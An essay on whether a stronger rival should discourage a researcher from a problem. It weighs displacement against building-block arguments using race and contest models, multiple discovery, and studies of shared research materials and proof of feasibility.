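# Should a stronger researcher on the same problem discourage you? The displacement and building-blocks arguments

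## The question and the distinctions it needs

Many researchers find that someone more able is working on the problem they care about. Some take this as a reason to leave the problem, and others as a reason to stay. Mathematicians and scientists who advise students have written about this choice, and historians and economists of science have studied the related question of what happens to others in a field when its strongest members arrive, die or publish first. More recently the question has come up in artificial intelligence (AI), where the stronger party may be a richer laboratory or a machine.

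### One person per problem

A man choosing a research topic names a few people who he thinks do the best work on the most important topics. He is right that they are cleverer than he is. They work on topics A, B and C, so he concludes that he should work on D or E.

That "therefore" depends on a premise he hasn't stated. He seems to imagine people ranked by ability and problems ranked by importance, with the first person matched to the first problem, the second to the second, and so on. In this picture, each problem has room for only one person, and the people ranked above him have taken the good ones.

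The man's conclusion would follow if each problem had room for only one person and the value of putting a person on a problem were ability multiplied by importance. Suppose two people have abilities of 3 and 2, and two problems have importance of 10 and 4. Putting the stronger person on the more important problem gives 3×10 + 2×4 = 38, while swapping them gives 3×4 + 2×10 = 32. The gap is always the difference in ability times the difference in importance, here 1×6, so the first arrangement gives the higher total whatever the numbers are.

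The weak point is the assumption of a single place, because any number of people can work on a research problem at once. The man therefore has to compare what he would add at A with what he would add at D. Say that a solution to A is worth 100 and a solution to D is worth 20. The stronger researcher alone has a 50% chance of solving A. Nobody is working on D, and the man would have a 20% chance of solving it by himself, so he would add 4 there. If his joining A raises the chance of a solution from 50% to 56%, he adds 6 and should stay with A. If he raises it only to 52%, he adds 2 and should move to D. His two lists don't show which increase is closer to the truth, and most of the disagreement over discouragement is about the size of that increase.

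### What "smarter" has to mean

The man was also wrong to assume that people form a single list, because a rival can be ahead in ability (quickness, inventiveness, care), in knowledge, in resources such as money, equipment and assistants, or by having started earlier. A famous professor with a large group may have more resources and knowledge than a good doctoral student but less time for the problem. These leads also last for different lengths of time. Much of a rival's knowledge becomes available to everyone once it is published. A head start may shrink if the leader gets stuck, or grow if early results bring in students and grants. A newcomer can sometimes share the rival's resources by joining the group. Ability does not transfer, and it is usually what people have in mind when they feel outclassed, even where the visible gap comes mostly from the other three.

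Tao (2007), in *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, breaks the comparison up in a similar way. He grants that at any given time some mathematicians are faster, more experienced, more knowledgeable, more efficient, more careful or more creative than others. Of these six advantages, at least experience and knowledge come with time. He adds that even the greatest mathematicians are weak in some aspects of research. Tao is one of the strongest mathematicians alive, so he has seen the top of the profession first-hand. But he was writing advice for his own graduate students, which gave him some reason to be encouraging.

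Researchers differ in style as well as in strength. In *Two Cultures*, Nielsen describes two idealised types, which he does not regard as exclusive. The problem-solver works intensively on well-posed technical problems, often ones the whole field knows about, and tends to measure prestige by difficulty. The problem-creator is good at finding questions. Ranking researchers by technical power will put most problem-solvers above most problem-creators, and it will not measure the ability to find questions. A stronger rival is probably also a bigger worry for the problem-solver, since other solvers will have noticed any famous open problem too.

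A small example shows how far the single list can mislead. Vera and Tom both want to know why a certain infection has stopped responding to a drug. Their skills, marked out of ten, are these:

| Skill | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical modelling | 9 | 5 |
| Laboratory technique | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge of patient records | 3 | 8 |

Vera leads on two of the three skills and has the higher total, 19 to 17, so most people would call her the stronger researcher. Suppose one part of the problem depends 60% on modelling, 30% on laboratory work and 10% on records. Weighting the marks accordingly gives Vera 7.8 and Tom 5.0. If another part depends 20% on modelling, 10% on laboratory work and 70% on records, Tom scores 7.0 and Vera 4.6. Which of them is "smarter in the relevant respects" therefore depends on the part of the problem in question.

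Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The entry *Pareto Efficiency* on the discussion site LessWrong defines the Pareto front as the set of all such outcomes. By analogy, a researcher is on the Pareto front for skills if no other person is at least as good at everything and better at something. Vera and Tom are both on it. A rival who is better at every relevant skill is much rarer than one who is better overall.

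But such rivals do exist. Suppose Vera spends some years in a hospital and raises her mark for records from 3 to 9. She now beats Tom on both parts of the problem, by 8.4 to 5.0 on modelling and by 8.8 to 7.0 on records. If the scores stand for progress per month, Vera gives up 0.95 units of progress on modelling for each unit she makes on records, while Tom gives up only 0.71. Tom therefore has the comparative advantage in records, which means that he gives up less by doing that work, even though Vera does it better. Concluding from Vera's lead that only she should work on the problem would, in Tao's terms, mistake absolute advantage for comparative advantage.

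### Credit, contribution and enjoyment

A stronger rival may discourage a researcher for several different reasons. She may worry about losing credit, especially priority, which matters most in science and goes to whoever publishes a result first. She may doubt her counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happens if she does the work and what happens if she does not. Or she may doubt that she can enjoy the work and respect herself while doing it.

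Suppose that Lena, a mathematician, spends two years on a conjecture while a stronger mathematician, unknown to her, works on it too. He finishes in June. If Lena finishes in July, she loses priority, and the world gets the theorem no sooner than it would have without her. If she finishes in May, she gets priority and perhaps a better job, and the world gets the theorem a month sooner. For the same effort, finishing two months earlier takes her from almost no credit to almost all of it, but brings the theorem forward by only a month.

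Or suppose Lena never tries to prove the conjecture, and instead writes a program that tests it on thousands of cases. The stronger mathematician notices a pattern in the output and finishes two years earlier than he otherwise would have. Lena's only credit is a line of thanks at the end of his paper, but her contribution is about twenty-four times what it was when she won the race by a month. She may have loved the hopeless attempt at a proof and found the programming very boring.

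Historians call it multiple discovery when two people independently reach the same result at about the same time, as in the race. Counting the loser's contribution as zero is a simplification, because her proof may use a method that works elsewhere or confirm a result that others had doubted. A researcher must also decide before anyone knows the finishing dates. If Lena has a one-in-five chance of being first, and would be eighteen months ahead on average when she is, the expected gain is 3.6 months, and more if there is a real chance that the stronger mathematician will give up. To decide whether to work on the conjecture at all, she would have to compare that gain with what she could do elsewhere in the same two years.

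In 2010 a user of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, wrote that people like Gauss and Euler make mathematics, and that with so many clever people at work there might be "nothing left for someone such as myself", except perhaps to serve as cannon fodder. William Thurston, a leading geometer, replied in *What Does a Mathematician Do?* that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. He added that understanding decays as experts retire and die, conventions change, and old papers become hard to read. If he is right, counting only who proves what first leaves out a large part of what mathematicians contribute, including the work of keeping known ideas understood. The questioner had dismissed that part as insignificant.

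Thurston went further and advised the questioner to follow heart and passion, because nobody is wise enough to work out the effects of their own research. This is harder to accept, because if the effects are wholly unknowable, a researcher has no more reason to think her work valuable than to think it pointless. Also, even if we can't predict the result of a single career, we can still learn something from what happened in many.

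A stronger colleague can make research less enjoyable for the weaker researcher without reducing her contribution. Enjoyment matters because, according to Nielsen's *Principles of Effective Research* (2004), effective research depends on a strong desire to do it, and a person who doesn't find it exciting and enjoyable at least some of the time might as well do something else that is. The weaker researcher brings an idea and hears that her colleague rejected it last year. She proves something useful, and within a week he has a more general version. He may well have needed her result to get there, but the experience is still unpleasant. For other people, working with someone stronger is the best part of the job. Tao tries to ease the discomfort by observing that professional mathematics, unlike a sport, aims to increase understanding, including one's own, and nobody has to come first for that.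 Whether this helps probably depends on how much of a person's self-respect rested on coming first.

### Better for whom?

The man who moved to topic D might have done so for his own benefit. A capable person in a neglected area gets noticed, so moving there may suit him very well even if he would have done more good at A. A choice can also be good for society but bad for the person who makes it. Imagine a thousand people who each give up a better-paid career, worth 1 unit more to them, for a one-in-a-thousand chance at a discovery worth 5,000 units. If discoverers keep a tenth of the value of what they find, each person gives up 1 and expects to get back 0.5. A friend should advise each of them against it, even though society as a whole would give up 1,000 for an expected return of 5,000.

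The gap arises from spillovers, the benefits that one researcher's work brings to others who did not pay for it. Where spillovers are large, self-interest will draw too few people into a problem. Rewards for finishing first can draw in too many. In Lena's race, the winner took nearly all the credit for bringing the theorem forward by a month. So "should I be discouraged?" may have one answer for the researcher's own career and another for the world, and neither a yes nor a no to the first settles the second.

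### Three positions

According to the displacement argument, a researcher's work has little or no value if a stronger researcher is working on the same problem. The stronger one will find the same things sooner or do the work better, so the weaker one should choose a problem that nobody of that calibre is working on.

The building-blocks argument is that other people's progress makes one's own work more productive by supplying tools, examples to learn from and proof of feasibility. Proof of feasibility means knowing that something can be done, as distinct from knowing how to do it. On this view, a stronger researcher's arrival can be good news for everyone else working on the problem.

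The third position rests on division of labour. The strongest researchers have limited time, so weaker ones can take the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, including tasks that the stronger ones would do better if they had time.

People who hold these positions often have different cases in mind. The cases differ mainly in overlap, meaning how far two researchers work on the same narrow question with the same methods. Lena and her rival overlapped almost completely when both were trying to prove the conjecture, and hardly at all when she was writing software, though anyone would have said they were working on the same problem both times. People use "the same problem" for everything from a shared lemma to a shared interest in curing cancer.

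Everything above assumes that a result is worth having and that sooner is better. In AI, whether people accept this can depend on whether the work is capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Someone who thinks that more capable systems are arriving too fast will reject the assumption for capabilities research, and may think that a researcher who joins a strong capabilities team and speeds it up by a month has made a negative counterfactual contribution.

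## The case for being discouraged: displacement

Suppose again that Lena is trying to prove a conjecture and that a stronger mathematician is trying to prove it too. The displacement argument for giving it up has four premises:

1. The rival is working on the same question as Lena.
2. He will probably finish first.
3. The first result takes most of the value.
4. Lena's time has other uses.

If any of these is false, Lena may have good reason to carry on. Her rival may want a proof that covers every dimension, while she wants a method for three dimensions that a computer can run. His success would leave much of her work to do. He may also be unlikely to finish first, even though he is stronger. Hamming (1986), drawing on thirty years at Bell Laboratories, said in his talk *You and Your Research* that most great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else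 when they see a way into one. So a famous researcher who is "interested in" a problem may not have worked on it for years, though he will move fast if he sees a way in. If Lena has nothing better to do, she gives up little by continuing.

The displacement argument depends mostly on the claim that the first result takes most of the value. If a second proof were worth nearly as much, Lena would have a reason to go on even if she expected to lose. The claim is close to true for credit. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to the writer Brian Potter, whose account the blog (Roughly) Daily reprints. The legal dispute that followed cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour. In a later version of his talk, Hamming said that people soon forget those who come in after the first. But it hardly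 mattered to telephone users whether Bell or Gray had won.

### A level above one's own

Whether the rival will finish first depends on how far ahead he is, which the weaker researcher is badly placed to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, described this difficulty from the weaker side in *The Level Above Mine* (2008). He had lent a friend a book on probability by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and the friend compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, since vampires in fantasy fiction grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and the friend awkwardly said no.

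Yudkowsky asked Marcello Herreshoff, who knew him well, whether he had met anyone with substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named John Conway, a mathematician he had met at a summer camp. Yudkowsky considered several explanations. Herreshoff might never have seen him work on a subject he had mastered as thoroughly as Conway had mastered mathematics. Conway's mind might be specialised for mathematics and do less well at AI research. Or Conway might simply be better along every dimension, in which case a young Conway who learned the basics of Yudkowsky's field might quickly solve problems that had troubled Yudkowsky for years. Yudkowsky said he had accepted this last possibility, though it hurt.

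He also thought that people can't tell apart levels too far above their own. Someone had once earnestly told him that he was very bright and ought to go to college. He made what he called a wild guess that differences start to blur at around one standard deviation above oneself, or 15 points on a typical IQ scale. If that is even roughly right, Lena may know that her rival is ahead but not whether he is twice as fast as she is or twenty times as fast.

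Yudkowsky did not conclude that he should leave the field. He was writing partly for some younger reader who might overtake him, and he wanted to show how he had succeeded and warn about his mistakes so that this reader would lose less time. But he would not offer the usual consolation that someone less brilliant than Jaynes or Conway can still do important things in a chosen field, because he knew "that's not how it works".

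The essay doesn't explain how it does work. A commenter called Kragen asked, and pointed out that Hamming seemed to assert exactly what Yudkowsky had refused to say. Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to talk about the importance of effort if you happen to be Hamming. He compared ability to the ante in poker, the stake players must put in before they receive any cards. Someone who can afford the ante at a high-stakes table can talk about how little it matters compared with good play, but someone who can't afford it never gets to play.

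This reason for discouragement is separate from displacement, though people easily confuse the two. If Lena can't meet the ante, she would fail to prove the conjecture even if her rival retired tomorrow. His presence then matters only as weak evidence of how much ability the problem takes, since strong people also work on problems that weaker people could solve.

Hamming's talk bears on the ante, though less decisively than Kragen's question suggests. Hamming said that quite a few members of the mathematics department at Bell Laboratories were far more able than he was but produced less. He blamed mainly a lack of commitment and personality defects. He had once stormed into the office of his boss, Hendrik Bode, to ask how John Tukey, a statistician slightly younger than he was, could know so much. Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard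 as Tukey for as many years. Another colleague, Bill Pfann, knew little mathematics and struggled to explain his idea for zone melting, a way of purifying materials. Hamming showed him how to use the computers, and Pfann eventually won all the prizes in his field.

These stories show that, among people who already worked at Bell Laboratories, the ablest did not always produce the most. They don't show what happens to people who fall well short of that standard. Hamming told his audience of research staff that most of them probably had more than enough brains for first-class work, and Pfann had at least been able enough to get the job. Pfann's success also gave Hamming a reason to remember him, and nobody knows how many similar people failed.

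Bode's remark also has a discouraging side. Hamming took it to mean that knowledge grows like compound interest, so that someone who works 10% more than an equally able colleague will produce more than twice as much. If so, a hard-working rival pulls further ahead every year, though the gap looks smaller than Hamming claimed. Suppose a researcher's yearly output grows by 6% a year, and working 10% harder raises the growth rate to 6.6%. After forty years, the harder worker's yearly output is about 25% higher. For it to be twice as high, the ordinary researcher's output would have to grow by about 21% a year throughout. In the later version of the talk, Hamming admitted that he did not know the rate, though he thought it was well over 6%.

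The economist Robin Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, doubted that mathematical ability was the right thing to worry about. He wrote that it isn't much correlated with achievement outside mathematics, and that time spent improving it is time not spent thinking about other things. Yudkowsky answered that the problems he had to solve next would need more mathematics than he had used so far. They disagreed less than it seems, because Hanson was writing about intellectual work in general and Yudkowsky about his own next step. Herreshoff was fairly sure that Yudkowsky would never catch up with Conway in mathematics, but he denied that Conway was ahead in every respect. He said he was best able to detect mathematical ability because mathematics was his own strong suit, and it was his judgement that had started Yudkowsky's worry.

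### Multiple discovery

The history of science offers a more general reason for researchers to think they are replaceable. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. According to Kelly (2010), they had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. The standard examples in Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* include Newton and Leibniz on calculus and Darwin and Wallace on evolution by natural selection.

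The sociologist Robert Merton went further. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that the discoveries needing a special explanation are those that only one person ever made, and that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. As *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. (The idea of multiples has a similar history: Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all drawn attention to them time and again.)

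If Merton was right, someone else will eventually prove Lena's theorem if she doesn't, and the stronger mathematician is only the most visible of the people who might. The value of her work then depends on how soon they would do it. Kelly mentions three cases in chemistry, among them the liquefaction of oxygen, where the independent discoveries came within about a month of each other. In those cases the first discoverer may have brought the result forward by no more than that month. Cavendish's unpublished results suggest that the gap can be much longer. He found in the early 1770s that electrical force weakens with the square of distance, and Coulomb published that law in 1785. In 1781 he found something close to Ohm's law, which Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827.

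A list of multiples also can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. It errs in the other direction too, because it leaves out any researcher who dropped the problem after reading a rival's paper but might have had the result a year later. Hamming passed on a story of this kind, which he said he couldn't vouch for. In it, physicists at Berkeley had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but they were busy building more equipment and didn't analyse it before the discovery came from Europe. Hamming commented, "They came in second!", but the usual lists leave them out.

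A further objection is that many multiples overlap only in part. Ogburn and Thomas name five men who each had a claim to the steamboat. Jouffroy ran a boat on the Saône in 1783, Rumsey drove his by pumping water out of the stern, and Fulton began a regular passenger service on the Hudson in 1807. These count as one invention only if "steamboat" means any boat that moves by steam. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented the integrated circuit in 1959, but Kilby's first version joined its parts with fine wires, while Noyce's used metal lines laid down on the chip itself, which suited mass production much better. If either man had been missing, the world would still have had an integrated circuit, but it would have lacked something he supplied. It is easier to find two people who made the same invention when the invention is described more abstractly. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly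 himself claims only that the same "abstracted inventions" would appear again, in roughly the same order, if history were run again.

When Hamming arrived at Bell Laboratories, he shared an office with Claude Shannon, whom he considered the more productive of the two. Shannon was creating information theory while Hamming was creating coding theory, and Hamming thought it suspicious that both should happen in the same place at the same time. Both men were concerned with sending messages reliably, but their work overlapped little enough for both to do important work. Shannon proved that good codes must exist by showing that the average random code is good, which doesn't tell an engineer which code to use. Hamming constructed particular codes that correct errors.

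Even when two researchers' work overlaps completely, multiple discovery reduces the stronger researcher's contribution as well as the weaker one's. If Gray would have given the world the telephone the same day, Bell added very little by being first. Anyone who cites multiple discovery to argue that weaker researchers don't matter should, to be consistent, say the same about the winners.

### A race between two researchers

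In a simple model of Lena's position, each researcher's chance of finishing is the same every day, no matter how long they have been working. The rival finishes at a rate of 0.5 a year, so he would take 2 years on average working alone. Lena's rate is 0.1 a year, so she would take 10 years on average, also working alone.

When somebody finishes, the chance that it is Lena equals her share of the combined rate:

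0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6

With both of them at work, the combined rate is 0.6 a year, so the expected wait for a proof is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 years. Without Lena it would be 2 years, so her work shortens the expected wait by four months.

When she wins, the rival would still have needed another 2 years on average, because his chance of solving the problem on any given day never changes. Multiplying her chance of winning by this average lead gives four months again.

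The displacement argument is strong for credit, because Lena will probably work for many months and get little or nothing. It is weaker for contribution, because the value of the four months her work saves on average depends on the result. If they were working on a vaccine that would save 1,000 lives a month, Lena's work would save 4,000 lives on average, even though she would have only a one in six chance of being first. The number of months saved also depends on how hard the problem is, while her chance of being first doesn't. In the table below, the rival is always five times as fast as Lena.

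| Rival's rate per year | Lena's rate per year | Her chance of being first | Wait without her | Wait with her | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 2.4 months | 2 months | 12 days |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 6 | 2 years | 1 year 8 months | 4 months |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 in 6 | 20 years | 16 years 8 months | 3 years 4 months |

So a weaker researcher has more reason to stay with a problem on which even the best people are slow. Researchers also tend to have trouble distinguishing levels of ability above their own, which makes it hard for them to judge how much their work would help. With Lena's rate fixed at 0.1, if her rival is twice as fast, she has a one-in-three chance of being first, and her work brings the solution forward by 20 months on average. If the rival is twenty times as fast, her chance is 1 in 21, and the average gain is about nine days.

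A defender of displacement can reply that Lena could use her time elsewhere. Suppose everyone else working on a neglected problem has a combined rate of 0.05 a year, and Lena's rate is again 0.1. Her joining would cut the expected wait from 20 years to 6 years and 8 months, a saving of 13 years and 4 months, which is forty times what she saves on the conjecture. Measured by contribution, she should stay with the conjecture only if having its proof a year earlier is worth more than forty times as much as having the other result a year earlier. This is the best form of the argument about contribution, and it works even if her work on the conjecture has some value. But the neglected problem has to be worth solving, and some problems are neglected because nobody would gain much from the answer.

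All these figures assume that the two researchers work independently and learn nothing from each other. If Lena uses the same method as her rival and it can't work, both will fail, so she adds nothing in the cases where a second researcher is most needed. If she uses a different method, she may succeed when his fails. And if either can use the other's partial results, both may finish sooner.

The constant daily chance is a strong assumption as well. It fits a search for a clever idea, which may come on any day, better than it fits steady work. If the rival were instead certain to finish in exactly 2 years, Lena's chance of beating him would hardly change, at 18%, but she would save only a little over two months on average, because whenever she won he would already be close to finishing. A routine 400-page calculation is the extreme case. If he does five pages a day and she does one, she will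 never be first, and if her pages are the same as his she contributes nothing. Displacement is nearly complete for this kind of work, where everyone knows the steps and only speed counts.

The model also gives the loser no credit at all, and economists have since measured what scientists actually lose by coming second.

### How hard to try

Lena's rate was fixed in the race, but in practice she and her rival each decide how much effort to put in, taking the other into account. Economists study this with a contest model in which each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. They have used it for lobbying, lawsuits and research, and the same reasoning can apply to companies or AI laboratories.

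Let the prize be worth 1, and let each unit of effort cost 1 to either of them. If Lena puts in *x* and her rival puts in *y*, her expected gain is her chance of winning minus her costs:

*x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

A little more effort raises her chance of winning at a rate of *y* / (*x* + *y*)². She should add effort until that rate falls to 1, the amount a unit of effort subtracts from her payoff. The rival reasons in the same way. If a unit of effort also subtracts 1 from the rival's payoff, both stop at 1/4, since (1/4) / (1/2)² = 1. Each then has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

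Suppose the rival becomes stronger, so that a unit of effort costs him only 1/3. In the new balance, Lena's effort is 3/16 and his is 9/16, for a total of 3/4. A little more effort would raise Lena's chance of winning at a rate of (9/16) / (3/4)² = 1, which matches her cost per unit. For him the rate is (3/16) / (3/4)² = 1/3, which matches his. Lena has cut her effort by a quarter, from 4/16 to 3/16, and her chance of winning has halved to 1/4. Her expected gain has fallen further, from 1/4 to 1/4 − 3/16 = 1/16.

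With a prize of 1, her expected gain in this model equals the square of her chance of winning. Against a rival whose effort costs a ninth as much as hers, her chance would be 1 in 10 and her expected gain only 1/100. The gain never reaches zero, so if effort were her only cost, she would always do best to make some attempt.

But most research requires some preparation. Suppose Lena must first learn a technique, which subtracts 1/10 from her expected gain however hard she works afterwards. Against an equal, she still expects to gain 1/4 − 1/10 = 0.15. Against the stronger rival, she expects to lose 0.0375, so she should stay out. A better-paid use of her time would have the same effect. So a rival who would only slightly reduce her effort on a problem she already knows may keep her from starting on a new one.

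If Lena stays out, the world may lose more than her own effort. In the model, where the prize stands for credit, the rival put in 9/16 because she was competing with him. With no competitor, he can win with almost no effort. A real mathematician also wants to know the answer, so he probably wouldn't stop. But if he has ten or twenty other problems in mind, as Hamming thought the best scientists do, he may well put this one aside for a year once nobody is competing with him.

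## The case for carrying on: other people's progress as building blocks

Imagine that the man who moved to topic D explains his choice to a friend, and that she thinks he was wrong. She might give him ten replies:

1. Any number of people can work on one topic.
2. So people should feel free to choose the same topic, instead of taking one each.
3. A stronger researcher overshadows a weaker one only if they ask the same narrow question and come to it from the same background.
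4. Two people may both be about to prove the same lemma, but nobody is about to finish a whole topic, so at that level nobody is redundant.
5. The strength of a field depends on more than the strength of its best member.
6. The best member could not make progress alone.
7. Strong researchers create resources that others can use.
8. Working where the strongest people are is a good way to become strong.
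9. Doing something that matters is more important than being the best at something.
10. If a problem had room for only one person, anyone who cared about it ought to be delighted to hear that nobody was working on it, which is absurd.

Most of the list rests on the fact that a topic is broader than any one person's question, which people easily forget. Someone who studies how mosquitoes find their victims does not get in the way of someone testing a malaria vaccine, however brilliant the vaccine researcher is. But a researcher spends her working day on a single question. Lena's rival has crowded her out of one conjecture, and hearing how large mathematics is helps her only if she is willing to work on another part of it.

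There is also more room for researchers than money to fund them. Suppose a foundation funds five malaria groups and Lena's group gets the last place. The sixth-ranked group gets nothing, so her contribution is only the difference between what her group achieves and what the sixth would have achieved with the same money. If a stronger group applies next year, Lena's group may lose its funding.

People can learn a lot from strong colleagues. Pfann might never have worked out his idea for zone melting if Hamming had not shown him how to use the computers. But successful groups also choose people who are already good, so we can't tell from their members' later success how much the group taught them.

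### Good news about the problem

The friend's last two replies share the idea that good news about a problem should not be bad news for someone who cares about it. Suppose Lena wants a disease cured. She ought to be dismayed to learn that nobody is studying it and glad to learn that a superb team has taken it up. A person who feels the opposite seems to care less about the cure than about being the one who finds it.

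This is a good answer to a worry about credit, but it doesn't address a worry about contribution. Someone on a beach who sees a swimmer in trouble is relieved to see a lifeguard already in the water. She also stays on the beach, because with a lifeguard there, she has less to do.

The race to prove the conjecture has the same structure. Anyone who wants the theorem should welcome the rival, because he brings it forward by more than eight years. But he also reduces Lena's contribution from the whole theorem to getting it four months sooner. She can be pleased about the theorem and still conclude that she should work on something else.

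She may also want her own work to make a difference, which isn't quite the same as wanting credit. This is a natural thing to want from a career, and few people would call it vain. But her friend's argument that she should be glad for the problem's sake gives her no way to satisfy this wish, because it is about her own life.

To answer the worry about contribution, the friend has to show that Lena's own work achieves more with the rival's tools, proof of feasibility or examples than it would have without him.

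### Tools

A tool that someone else has built saves a researcher work. Biologists who want to study a tumour need cells that behave like it, and developing a reliable line of such cells can take years. Once somebody has a line and is willing to share it, others can start with the experiment.

The benefit is hard to measure because papers whose materials are held in a library may attract more citations either because the materials are easy to get or because libraries collect the most useful ones. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying materials that were transferred for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. The American Type Culture Collection in Virginia is a biological resource centre, which stores cells and microorganisms, checks their identity and supplies them to researchers. In the early 1980s it began to take over two collections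 of tumour and immune cells from the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, which were under financial pressure. In 1994 it began to take over a third because the scientist who ran it was leaving the National Cancer Institute.

Furman and Stern found 108 articles that had described materials in these collections, and paired each with another article from the same journal and year, usually on a similar subject. They compared yearly citations before and after the move, adjusting for article age and calendar year. Citations rose by between 57% and 135%, depending on the statistical method. Articles from the three collections were already cited more than their partners before the move, so selection explains some of the difference between them. But there was no clear upward trend in the nine years before the move. The gain was about 40% soon after the move and more than 125% ten years later, when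 researchers have usually stopped using a paper.

Researchers might have switched from one cell line to another, in which case science as a whole would have gained little. Furman and Stern tested this by checking closely related articles by the same authors, which should have lost citations if researchers were switching, and found that they gained some. This makes it unlikely that researchers were switching between one author's materials, but it is weaker evidence that they weren't switching away from other people's.

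Other researchers could already read the papers and obtain the materials from the earlier collections, so the move mainly made access easier and the materials more trustworthy. Trust mattered because Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators had shown in the 1970s that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of others, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. If the gain came partly from trust, it should be larger for articles that readers had more reason to doubt. This fits the increases reported in MIT News' *How research goes viral*, which were 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones.

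A tool can also be useful to someone its maker never had in mind. In the late 1960s biologists found a bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park and put a sample in a culture collection, though nobody saw a practical use for it. More than 15 years later Kary Mullis used it in developing the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, for which he won a Nobel Prize. The biologists weren't competing with Mullis, and their work meant he didn't have to collect the bacterium himself.

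A second natural experiment involves genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering them, Cre-lox and Onco. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) describes how academics once needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. Academics already had open access to mice made by the more common knock-out method, so those mice could serve as a comparison.

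In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) counted citations to the articles that first described each of 2,171 mice, 130 of which the agreements covered. After the agreements, citations to the articles on those 130 mice rose by 30% relative to the others. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by authors who had cited it rose by 13%, which could have been chance. Keywords that were new to research on a given mouse rose by 26%, and old keywords did not rise. In the 2016 version, Murray and colleagues also found that open access did not reduce the creation of new mice, which was a risk if people make mice for profit.

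Both studies count citations, which are a rough measure of research and an even rougher measure of discovery, and neither team compared stronger researchers with weaker ones. But both teams found that the people who benefited were mostly doing something different. In the study of cells, citations from papers that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150%, while those from papers in a single subject fell slightly. This is encouraging for a researcher whose work overlaps little with her rival's.

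It is less encouraging for Lena, because a researcher has most reason to keep his tools from his closest competitors. In 2004, Melina Fan was finishing a doctorate in biology when she asked 20 laboratories for plasmids, small pieces of DNA she needed for her project. In *Sharing Made Easy*, Scudellari quotes her as saying that maybe only half replied. The neuroscientist Gordon Fishell told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that there are "a million and one things you can say" to avoid giving out mice. Scientists who get no answer are often reluctant to complain, because they may want to work with the same people later. So when a rival's work overlaps heavily with Lena's, his tools may reach her late or never, which is also when he is most likely to displace her.

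### Proof of feasibility

Suppose Lena knows of ten approaches to a problem, and each takes a year to try. She thinks there is a 50% chance that none of them works, and a 5% chance for each approach that it is the one that does. If she tries nine and they all fail, the chance that the tenth will work is only 1 in 11, because the two remaining possibilities started at 5% and 50%. Most people would stop there. But if she hears that somebody else has succeeded with one of the ten, she knows that it must be the one she hasn't tried.

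The news helps her, even though nobody has told her how he did it, because it removes the risk of a dead end. It helps most when she had serious doubts and nothing else stops her from trying. If she had been 95% sure from the start that one of the approaches would work, she would still have given the tenth about a two-in-three chance after nine failures, and would probably have tried it without the news.

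The atomic bomb is the usual example. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg at first did not believe it, and spoke of needing about a ton of the explosive form of uranium. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture explaining roughly how such a bomb would work with far less of it. He had learned a few things from the newspapers, but he worked out most of it by rethinking a problem he now knew had an answer.

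The Soviet bomb is weaker evidence, though people cite it more often. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a committee to build a bomb as fast as possible, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The news of Hiroshima plainly made Stalin willing to spend more. But the Americans had also published a general account of their project, the Smyth Report, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to Soviet agents. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The work took four years with the news, the general account and the stolen details together, and nobody can say how long it would have taken with the news alone.

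Keeping results secret doesn't always keep their feasibility secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

The other favourite story comes from athletics, and its popular version exaggerates how many runners soon followed Roger Bannister, who ran the first mile in under four minutes at Oxford on 6 May 1954. In that version, everyone had thought it impossible until Bannister did it, and dozens of runners followed within a year. John Landy was the only other man to do it in the next twelve months, running 3:58.0 in Finland 46 days after Bannister. László Tábori, Chris Chataway and Brian Hewson all did it in a single race in London on 28 May 1955, which brought the total to five men by the end of that year.

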